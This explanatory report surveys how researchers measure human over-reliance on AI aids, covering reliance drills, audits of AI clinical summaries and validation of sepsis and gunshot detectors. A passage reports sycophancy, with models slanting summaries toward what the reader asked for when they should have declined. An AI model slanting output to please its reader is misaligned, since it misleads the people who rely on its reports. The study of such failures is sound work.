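Someone can improve their results by following an aid more often, or by getting better at noticing when it is wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes cases where the aid is right from cases where it is wrong, and bias measures whether they lean towards following or overriding it when unsure.

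In the guard's case, a switch to right advice counts as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate H is the relative AI reliance, 0.60, and the false-alarm rate F is one minus the relative self-reliance, 0.30. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the guard, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.78. A guard who switched equally often whether the label was right or wrong would score zero. Bias is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, here about 0.14, which means the guard has a slight tendency to keep their own answers.

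Suppose a manager praises the software, and the guard then switches in 31 of the 40 cases with right advice and keeps the original answer in only 10 of the 20 with wrong advice. Right answers among the 60 disagreements rise from 38 to 41, but d′ is 0.76, practically unchanged, while c has moved to −0.38. The guard is no better at spotting bad labels and just follows the software more often, which helps only because the software is usually right when the two disagree. If the software were right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, the guard's old switching rates would give 40 right answers and the new ones about 36.

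In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. This fits a change in bias better than a change in sensitivity, though a difference may have gone undetected.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width. It also gives no finite value when a proportion is exactly 0 or 1, which often happens if someone sees only five or six pieces of wrong advice. Researchers then have to adjust the counts, which can affect the result.

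*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that expresses the two problems as losses. It starts from a contradiction in earlier studies. Many teams of a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests people follow it too little, yet most of their errors come from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests they follow it too much. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They compare this share with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

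Suppose 40 of the guard's 60 disagreements with the software involve sharp clips, of which the software labels 36 correctly, and the other 20 involve blurred clips, of which it labels 4 correctly. An ideal guard would follow the software on sharp clips and ignore it on blurred ones, and would be right 36 + 16 = 52 times. The real guard followed the software 30 times and was right 38 times. Guo and colleagues then ask how well an ideal guard would do if allowed to follow the software only 30 times. Following it on 30 sharp clips would give 27 right answers. Ignoring it on the other ten sharp clips would give 1 more, and ignoring it on the blurred clips would give 16, for a total of 44.

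The reliance loss is the 8 right answers, from 52 down to 44, that the guard loses by following the software too seldom. The discrimination loss is the 6 answers, from 44 down to 38, lost by following it on the wrong clips. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgements could add. Always following the software would give 40 right answers, so that maximum is 12, and the losses are 0.67 and 0.50. The guard under-relies on the software overall and also accepts six of its wrong labels, and separating the two losses shows that these findings are consistent. Giving the guard figures on the software's accuracy would probably reduce the first loss, and marking blurred clips would probably reduce the second.

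Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test. They found that participants had followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, but making people more sceptical would have addressed the smaller problem.

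The weak point of this method is that it uses an ideal decision-maker as the standard. The best choice is easy to calculate when there are only two kinds of clip, but researchers can only estimate it when every case is a different text. Treating each observed outcome as knowable in advance sets the standard too high, and grouping similar cases sets it too low. Guo and colleagues calculated both standards and reached the same conclusions with each, but patient charts might vary more than their test questions did.

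### Measures for work under time pressure

All these scores measure the final decision. But a commander or dispatcher also has to notice things in time, and one who has lost track of events may still make the right decision by luck.

The engineer Mica Endsley, who set out the three levels of situation awareness, devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to test them. In a simulated fire, the experimenter freezes the exercise at a moment the commander can't predict, blanks the screens and asks what the temperature is on the third floor, where the fire has spread and which part of the roof will be unsafe in five minutes. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. A commander who works from an AI summary might correctly answer that the fire is above the ceiling but be unable to give any temperatures.

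SAGAT works only where someone can pause the task and knows the true situation, which rules out real emergencies. Its questions may teach people what to watch. They also test memory, and a skilled operator may not memorise a reading that is always on the screen. One variant addresses the memory problem by keeping the displays visible and timing how long the operator takes to find the answer.

Eye trackers record where a person looks, for how long and how often they return to each display. Researchers can compare this pattern with the best way to divide attention among the displays, as in the flight-simulation study of complacency. People can look at a display without taking it in, so eye tracking gives stronger evidence that someone didn't check a display than that they took in what it showed.

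Logs of which sources people open are cheaper, and organisations can collect them during ordinary work, though they don't show whether people read what they open. A low rate of opening isn't bad in itself, so comparing the rates for sound and faulty summaries is more useful. If readers open the sources behind 10% of each, their checking catches errors only by chance. If the rate is 10% for sound summaries but 60% for faulty ones, they are responding to something in the text.

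Response time is hard to interpret on its own. An officer who accepts a report within two seconds can't have checked its sources, but taking a minute doesn't show that the officer checked them, because they may have spent that time on the radio.

Accuracy scores don't measure how long people take to recover from a failure. If a dispatcher's ambulance map freezes at 14:00, and the dispatcher notices at 14:04, works out the cause by 14:06 and has the true positions by radio at 14:09, recovery took nine minutes, four of them before the dispatcher noticed the problem. Researchers also have to account for people who never recover, because leaving them out makes the average too short. Suppose seven of ten dispatchers notice a fault after an average of two minutes, and the other three still haven't noticed when the exercise ends after 20. Counting those three at 20 minutes, the least it could have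 been, raises the average from two minutes to 7.4.

### Planted faults and reliance drills

Real errors are hard to study because they may be rare and people often fail to recognise them even afterwards. Researchers can plant errors instead. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations do the same with their staff. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes an AI system's output worse and watches whether the user follows it. Users who report the mistake pass. Hunter and colleagues compare drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

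To test for over-reliance with a drill, the investigator first chooses a mistake to plant in the advice users receive. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse with the advice than without it, so the mistake must be serious enough to cause that, but not so obvious that anyone would notice it. The investigator then assesses the risk, because an unannounced drill during normal work is more realistic but could hurt someone if the investigator fails to stop it in time. After the drill, the investigator checks that no false advice has had consequences, explains the exercise to the users and looks for side effects such as anxiety or excessive distrust. Hunter and colleagues consider live drills always too dangerous in settings such as nuclear command and control, and recommend using a training environment there instead. They report no results from actual drills.

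To test whether people catch errors, an investigator can plant them by editing the output by hand or instructing the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues got a language model to give a wrong diagnosis for an unusual heart sound, with a convincing explanation, on a question it normally answered correctly. Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself, and a pass rate applies only to errors like those planted. For example, a drill that plants only false statements doesn't test whether doctors notice omissions. To test that, the investigator would have to delete something true from the summary, such as an allergy recorded in the chart, and see whether the doctor notices that it is missing.

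Another flaw in the pass rule is that a user who rejects everything will pass every drill. Investigators therefore need to measure how often the same people reject correct output, and compare this false-alarm rate with the hit rate.

Psychologists have found that people searching for targets, such as weapons in X-rays of bags, miss a larger share when the targets are rare. If a drill plants faults in one summary in ten, but faults occur naturally in only one in a thousand, the drill will probably make staff look more vigilant than they are on an ordinary day.

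An organisation that plants only a few faults in summaries to test its staff gets too small a sample to measure a low miss rate. Suppose staff catch all of 300 planted faults. If their true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the organisation can conclude with 95% confidence only that staff miss fewer than about one fault in 100. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n faults without a miss is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faults. If one summary in 100 contains a planted fault and staff read 20 summaries a shift, even 300 faults would take 1,500 shifts.

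The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent tests. If ten people faced 30 faults each, the result is strong evidence about those ten but much weaker evidence about a new colleague. The result also provides no evidence about wrong names if all 300 faults were wrong dosages.

### Measures that fit a summary

Most of these methods come from tasks in which an AI gives a single answer that is known to be right or wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, and 20 used lay people or online crowd workers. They found little work on systems that write text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain why measuring agreement and switching does not work for such systems. A reader can accept one part of a text, doubt another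 and adopt its general direction without noticing. For example, an officer reading a summary may believe that two trucks crossed a bridge, question whether they carried supplies and never wonder whether there was a third truck.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, recording acceptance part by part. A researcher can divide a summary into separate statements and note whether the reader used, checked or rejected each one. This makes the four outcomes usable again for each statement, but it can't cover a statement that the summary should have contained and didn't. Another suggestion, measuring how much people edit an AI's draft, suits a police officer who signs a drafted report but not a commander who only reads a briefing.

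Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome: a person over-relies if they used the AI and did not reach their goal. In high-stakes work, this would often mislabel sound decisions as over-reliance. An officer who rightly closes a gate at a 5% risk of an armed vehicle will have closed it unnecessarily 19 times in 20. Their other proposals, to track which sources people open and to plant errors in controlled studies, are easier to apply to summaries.

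*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the work a person hands over to AI. Software records the person's screen and keystrokes and divides the work into steps. A model then estimates which steps an average person would have needed without AI. If the actual work took n steps and the estimated version takes m, the offloading score is (m − n)/m. A report that took 6 steps with AI and would have taken 10 without it scores 0.4. The steps without AI are simulated, since nobody does the task twice, but human raters found more than 85% of a sample of them plausible.

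To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 freelance developers a programming task with a time limit of either one hour or four hours. The average score was 0.451 under the short limit and 0.308 under the long one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). Developers also kept a larger share of the AI-written code under the short limit (15.2% against 5.2%), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.072). With 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the new score is a better measure of reliance than the share of code kept. The researchers also assumed that time pressure increases reliance, so the results are not separate evidence that it does.

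People can score high without relying too much on AI. Developers who offloaded more work generally understood their finished code less, but some scored fairly high on both offloading and understanding because they had used the AI to learn. The score is also less useful for a commander's briefing, because the estimated work without AI would include reading 6,000 records by hand, which nobody would do before dawn. Every reader of the summary would therefore score close to 1, whether or not they questioned it.

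Comparing groups can measure reliance without a first answer, a single recommendation or an imagined workflow. Suppose 80 doctors in a simulation each choose treatment for a patient whose chart records a penicillin allergy. Half receive an AI summary that mentions the allergy, and half receive the same summary without it. All can open the chart. If 2 of the first 40 prescribe penicillin and 12 of the second 40 do, the omission raised the error rate by 25 percentage points. A log of who opened the chart would show how many of the 12 never looked and how many looked but missed the allergy. The result would apply only to this omission in this kind of case, and it would not show which of the other 28 doctors searched for the allergy and which preferred another drug anyway.

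## Tests of AI summaries: what they leave out, change and invent

Researchers need to know how often summaries are wrong before they can measure whether people rely on them too much. Auditors measure this by comparing a summary with the records behind it. Medicine suits this work because a chart or a recorded consultation preserves most of what the summary should be based on.

### How an audit works

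Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest audits in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes on 25 mock general practice consultations, using 18 different set-ups, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors read each note sentence by sentence and marked anything the transcript did not support as an invention (AI researchers usually say "hallucination"). They also read the transcript sentence by sentence and marked anything clinically relevant that was missing from the note as an omission. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

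The doctors found inventions in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. These rates have different denominators, so it is easier to compare the averages per note, which were about 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions. Inventions were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions 286 to 84. Asgari and colleagues work for a company that makes AI note-taking software, so they had an interest in low figures.

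In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had an emergency physician score the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). They also distinguished inventions from alterations, in which the summary contradicts correct information in the source. For example, a briefing that reports three trucks when the drone log records two contains an alteration, while one that reports ammunition when the log doesn't mention any cargo contains an invention.

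### Why omissions are harder to find

An auditor can find inventions by checking each claim in the summary, but has to start from the source to find omissions. Lin, Welch and colleagues explain in *OmitEHR* (2026) that the auditor must decide which facts in the source matter and then look for each one in the summary. In Asgari and colleagues' study, this meant that doctors had to read 49,590 transcript sentences, compared with 12,999 sentences in the notes.

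Experts also disagree about which facts matter. *CARE* (2026) describes an automatic checker and scores it against two clinicians' judgements. On short consultation notes, the checker's measured loss on omissions was 6.7% against one clinician and 21.0% against the other, because they often disagreed about which omissions were important. Both figures are rough, since the test used only about 15 such notes.

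AI checkers have particular trouble detecting missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and had AI models rate both notes in each pair. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the faulty note from the sound one when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

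Rewording the instructions or letting several models vote did not solve the problem. The checkers improved when they listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. Even then, the more sensitive method caught only 37% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of sound notes.

Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors. But unlike a doctor who has just seen the patient, an officer reading about a bridge forty kilometres away cannot check the summary against memory.

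### Audits of GPT-4

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a summary tool built into a hospital's record system. In 2024, ten physicians tried it on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. The comments included 71 instances of praise, 46 reports of missing information and 5 reports of invented or wrong information. One physician found that a summary left out the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. Another found that a summary had changed the severity of a patient's heart-valve disease.

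The tool ran the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including its own answer. The physicians mentioned this limit 27 times, once because only two notes had fitted. Newer models can process far more text at once, which should reduce omissions from notes that didn't fit, but the tool left out the transplant assessment even though that note was in its input. The ratio of 46 to 5 is based on complaints, because nobody checked every sentence against the chart. If physicians noticed inventions more easily than omissions, the true ratio was higher.

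Williams and colleagues had two trainee emergency doctors check GPT-4's summaries of 100 real emergency visits. Of these, 47% left out relevant information, 42% contained an invention and 10% contained an alteration. A third had no errors, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5. Inventions would probably be less common in ordinary use, because in 15 of the 48 inventions GPT-4 had filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect privacy. In another 11, it had mentioned specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged.

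Most errors were trivial, so the average harm score was only 0.57 out of 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, meaning that they could have caused permanent harm. One summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, another left out that staff had raised a stroke alert, and a third left out an eye pressure measurement. Three such errors in 100 summaries are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a rate of 1% would mean one a day in a department that discharges 100 patients daily.

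Inventions can outnumber omissions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, reports 19 inventions, ten of them major, and one omission.

The instructions given to the model also affect the result. Asgari and colleagues reworded them and cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes, using the same version of GPT-4. They had repeatedly tested new wordings on mock consultations from the same small set, so the improvement might be smaller on new consultations. Major inventions rose from 4 to 25 when they had GPT-4 extract a list of facts and then write the note from that list, even though listing facts helped AI models check notes.

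### Audits of newer models

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) tested ten models, including GPT 5.3, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on the charts of 200 fictional patients. They built the patients from medical exam questions, so they knew what each chart should contain. The models left out 45% to 62% of the key findings, and the rate of invented findings was below 1%.

Some of these "omissions" may be details that a doctor would leave out on purpose, so the summaries did not necessarily lack half of what a doctor needs. Seven physicians summarised 13 of the same charts, and Park and colleagues scored their summaries and the models' from 0 to 1 on how well they covered the key findings and left out other material. The physicians averaged 0.05 and the models between 0.39 and 0.55. Yet the physicians did about as well as the best model at listing the patients' diagnoses, so they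 evidently understood the charts. The measure probably favours long lists of findings over the brief summaries that doctors write.

Models did worse when they had to find the records themselves. In a separate test on 100 patients, GPT 5.3 scored 0.34 when it received the relevant parts of the chart and 0.14 when it had to look them up through the record system. Part of the drop came from sessions that scored zero because they ended without a usable answer. A briefing system that selects its own records could have the same weakness, and its reader would see only the finished text.

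Lin and colleagues looked for omissions in summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 25 real hospital stays. They trained software on thousands of older, clinician-written summaries to recognize the kinds of sentences doctors tend to include. For each stay, the software picked out chart sentences of this kind that the AI summary did not cover, and two clinicians judged the ten strongest candidates. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. A different search method found an average of only 3.3 in the same summaries, so the number of omissions reported depends partly on the search method. The limit of ten candidates probably led to an undercount, but the clinicians also saw an AI-written explanation beside each candidate, which may have made them more likely to agree.

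None of these audits covers the newest models. Kahl, Williams, Asgari and their colleagues all tested versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models that Park and colleagues used.

### How the standard changes the count

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it considered important. Two AI reviewers, one of them the model that had proposed the errors, then had to reject every error they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled split decisions. The remaining 618 errors affected 31% of the notes. Excluding invented dates and invented patient names or sexes, details that a linked patient record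 would normally supply, the share was 25%.

Fox and colleagues then repeated the review on about a fifth of the notes, using a lenient instruction instead of the strict one. The same model confirmed 79% of the possible errors, up from 9%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error, depending on the standard.

Differences in standards could therefore explain much of the disagreement between audits. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit but between 54% and 86% in earlier ones by human reviewers. Studies that count the same way can produce similar results. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15% of notes, and the figure was 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians graded 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Published rates of invention range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*,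 so a hospital cannot choose between two products by comparing figures from separate audits. Even within one audit, the two worse scribes swapped ranks under the lenient standard.

A check by a physician on the team did not settle which standard is right. Without knowing which errors the AI reviewers had confirmed, the physician judged 20 of a sample of 21 confirmed errors to be genuine, along with all nine rejected errors mixed in with them. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to accept any error that someone points out to them.

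### Comparison with human authors

An AI's error rate is more informative when compared with that of the people who would otherwise write the summary. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven general practitioners write 70 fictional patient records, each covering ten visits. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions. The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall, with 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00 for GPT-4's. Raters found 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's.

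Raters thought GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to omit important information. But they judged its summaries free of superfluous material in only 41% of ratings, compared with 92% for the doctors' summaries. GPT-4 may have left out less partly because it was less selective, which matters to a reader who only skims. GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds per summary, while the doctors took seven minutes just to read the record. The raters were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

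Doctors also make some of the omissions that auditors count against AI. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had written their own notes on the patients whose drafts had omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI. According to the study, this suggests that the items mattered little, but doctors can also overlook things that matter.

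Human notes are also an unreliable standard for judging AI summaries. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger of their two collections, notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies, more than half of which were missing facts. The comparison was strict, since a doctor may reasonably leave out much of what a patient says. But an auditor who assumes such notes are correct and complete will mark an AI summary down for including facts that the doctor forgot.

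People did better than AI on some other tasks. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes for the next shift scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, while the AI's scored 4.52 and 4.06. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that human-written summaries of what matters to a patient were more correct than the AI versions and added less unsupported information.

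### Errors that change the meaning

A summary can mislead even when each of its statements has some basis in the source. The audit of AI scribes found these examples:

| In the consultation | In the AI's note |
|---|---|
| The clinic still has to arrange a heart tracing | The clinic did the tracing today |
| The doctor offers a choice of two antibiotics | The doctor prescribed both |
| The patient took their own temperature at home | The clinic measured the temperature |
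| The doctor mentions one splint, then chooses another | The patient received the first splint |

**Lost qualifiers.** In the first two examples, a plan or an option became a fact. In summaries of research, the same kind of error turns a result about a few patients into a claim about everyone. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones. If one human summary in ten overgeneralised, about one AI summary in three would. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest tested, including ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated from early 2025. People drop qualifiers too. In one note that Fox and colleagues checked, a clinician had recorded "i think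 you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

**Dates and order of events.** Two of the three scribes turned vague times into exact dates. One patient said that the pain had started "yesterday", and the note gave the date as August 9, 2026. A scribe may reasonably work out a date from the day of the visit, but the reader cannot tell that the patient did not give one. Other notes turned "last December" into December 2025, which contradicted the patient's stated age. Summaries can also get the order of events wrong. In the audit by Williams and colleagues, a summary gave a patient's final plan as waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, when the doctors had since decided that the patient could safely go home. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, surgeons gave AI summaries 35 low ratings for correctness, 26 of them for what at first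 looked like errors in dates after the operation.

**Summaries can merge conflicting sources into one story.** For a commander, a disagreement between two sources may be the most useful item in the file. In the splint example, the doctor made two incompatible statements, the second replacing the first, and two of the three scribes recorded the first as treatment given. This happened in only one consultation, so it shows that the error is possible but not how common it is. Park and colleagues did not deliberately put contradictions into their fictional charts, so the low rate of invention there does not show how models handle contradictions. To test this, an auditor could plant a penicillin allergy in one note and "no known allergies" in another, and pass only summaries that report the disagreement.

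**One source counted twice.** A physician in the study by Kahl and colleagues noticed that a summary listed the same bad reaction to a drug twice, under different sources. Everything in the summary was accurate, and the physician complained only of repetition. But a reader could think there were two reactions, or that a second source had independently confirmed the first. Either mistake would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is, as when an officer sees a scanner alert and then reads about it again in the shift summary. Checking each sentence against its source will not catch the error, because the source supports each one. An auditor could test for it by filing one report under two headings and checking whether the summary mentions two reports.

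**A slant towards what the reader asked or believes.** Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Park and colleagues tested something close to it by asking for summaries tailored to a medical specialty. When the patient had no findings relevant to that specialty, the right response was to decline. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 declined about 71% of the time, GPT 5.3 40% and Llama 4 Scout 16%. Rates of invention stayed below 4% in the specialty summaries, so most of the summaries that the models should have declined to write probably contained real findings that had little to do with the specialty. Similarly, an officer who asks for signs of an ammunition convoy could receive a list of true but irrelevant truck movements. The test did not vary the reader's beliefs. An auditor could do so by submitting the same records twice, once with a remark that the convoy probably carries ammunition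 and once with a remark that it probably carries food, and comparing the summaries.

### From clinical notes to other briefings

Error rates from medicine do not apply directly to intelligence, dispatch or crisis reports. A GP's note may condense a ten-minute conversation, and an auditor can reasonably check what happened to each relevant sentence. A 200-word briefing on 6,000 records has to leave out almost everything, so the auditor needs a list of the information the decision requires. Someone should write that list before seeing the summary, because the selection in a fluent summary can seem natural. Intelligence sources may also contradict each other or lie, which patients and colleagues do less often.

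All these audits compare a summary with records, and few auditors can check whether the records are accurate. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school, a summary that calls it a barracks will pass the audit. To find that error, someone has to test the sensors and databases that supply the records.

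## Tests of sensors and alarms: false signals, missed signals and delay

Engineers test a detector by checking its signals against independent evidence, such as shell casings for a gunshot sensor or a later diagnosis for a disease alarm. They also measure how long a true signal takes to reach the person who needs it.

### Why signals go wrong

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that many American police forces use, detects loud bangs with sensors spread across a neighbourhood and calculates where each bang came from. A company employee then reviews the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Both the software and the reviewer can mistake other noises for gunfire. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* lists 47 alerts in June 2023 that officers judged unfounded, for example because someone had set off firecrackers.

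Gunshot sensors can miss real shots when they are badly placed. ShotSpotter failed to detect 25 confirmed shootings in Manhattan in February 2022. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and it moved and replaced sensors there. The system met its target in every borough in the first half of 2023, so sensor placement was probably part of the problem.

Detection software can also fail when a scene differs from its training images. Maven's early models learned mostly from drone video of the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, the models could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret.

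Opponents cause some misreadings deliberately. In the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. Disguising real equipment can also cause misreadings. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) warns that image-recognition models may quickly go out of date as adversaries modify their equipment and camouflage. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government.

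People sometimes misinterpret an object that a detector has correctly identified. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is true, the detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy, because there was a vehicle.

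### From the test set to the hospital ward

Developers usually score a model on a test set of cases they kept out of its training. These cases tend to come from the same hospitals or cameras as the training data, so a model can score well by learning patterns that hold only there. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that patients, routines and data quality differ between hospitals.

Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers rate such scores by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

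Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, but a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites these two figures as a reason to test the model in other hospitals. Many of the correct alerts added little, because 660 of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model flagged received timely antibiotics. The other 183, whom the alert might have helped most, made up 7% of all sepsis patients.

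One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. In old records, such an order predicts a sepsis diagnosis well, because doctors who suspect sepsis prescribe antibiotics. On the ward, an alert based on the order comes too late to be useful, because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

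Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured this effect in 2024. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted all scores up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before clinicians had begun to test for or treat the disease. The lower figure is the lowest of the outside results for this version, which range up to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

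Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past records. For each system, they chose the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis patients in the test.

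| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted on suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for an alert (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported, so accuracy does not always fall in hospital use. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. Local adjustment may have helped the new version, but nobody tested it without that step. Each hospital needs its own test because thresholds differ between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the patients it catches with its own threshold of 14.

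The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis patients at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

How often an alert is right depends on the period it covers. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis during their stay. But a nurse would have had to check 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within four hours, because so few patients develop sepsis in any four-hour period.

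The new version kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. The model's median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, counting only patients it flagged before clinicians acted. In Oregon, it had almost no lead for a quarter of those patients.

The definition of sepsis may also make the model look more accurate than it is. A case counted only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could cause the patient to be counted as a case. The recorded sepsis rate did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives, which depends on how staff respond to them.

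### A gunshot detector in two cities

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on this formula:

alerts ÷ (alerts + undetected shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds)

In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter issued 102 alerts, failed to detect 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2 others, for a score of 102/122, or 84%. Every alert raises the score, even if the sound was a firecracker. Another 100 false alerts that month would have raised it to 91%, enough to meet the target. The comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract, and the NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* says the contract gives the company an incentive to over-report.

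The NYC Comptroller also checked how many alerts led officers to evidence of a shooting. In the eight months it sampled in 2022 and 2023, the share ranged from 8% to 20%. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not settle the other 771 (82%). The police department objected that evidence sometimes turns up later. A person can also fire a gun without leaving any trace that officers find. The share of correct alerts that month therefore lies between 13% and 95%.

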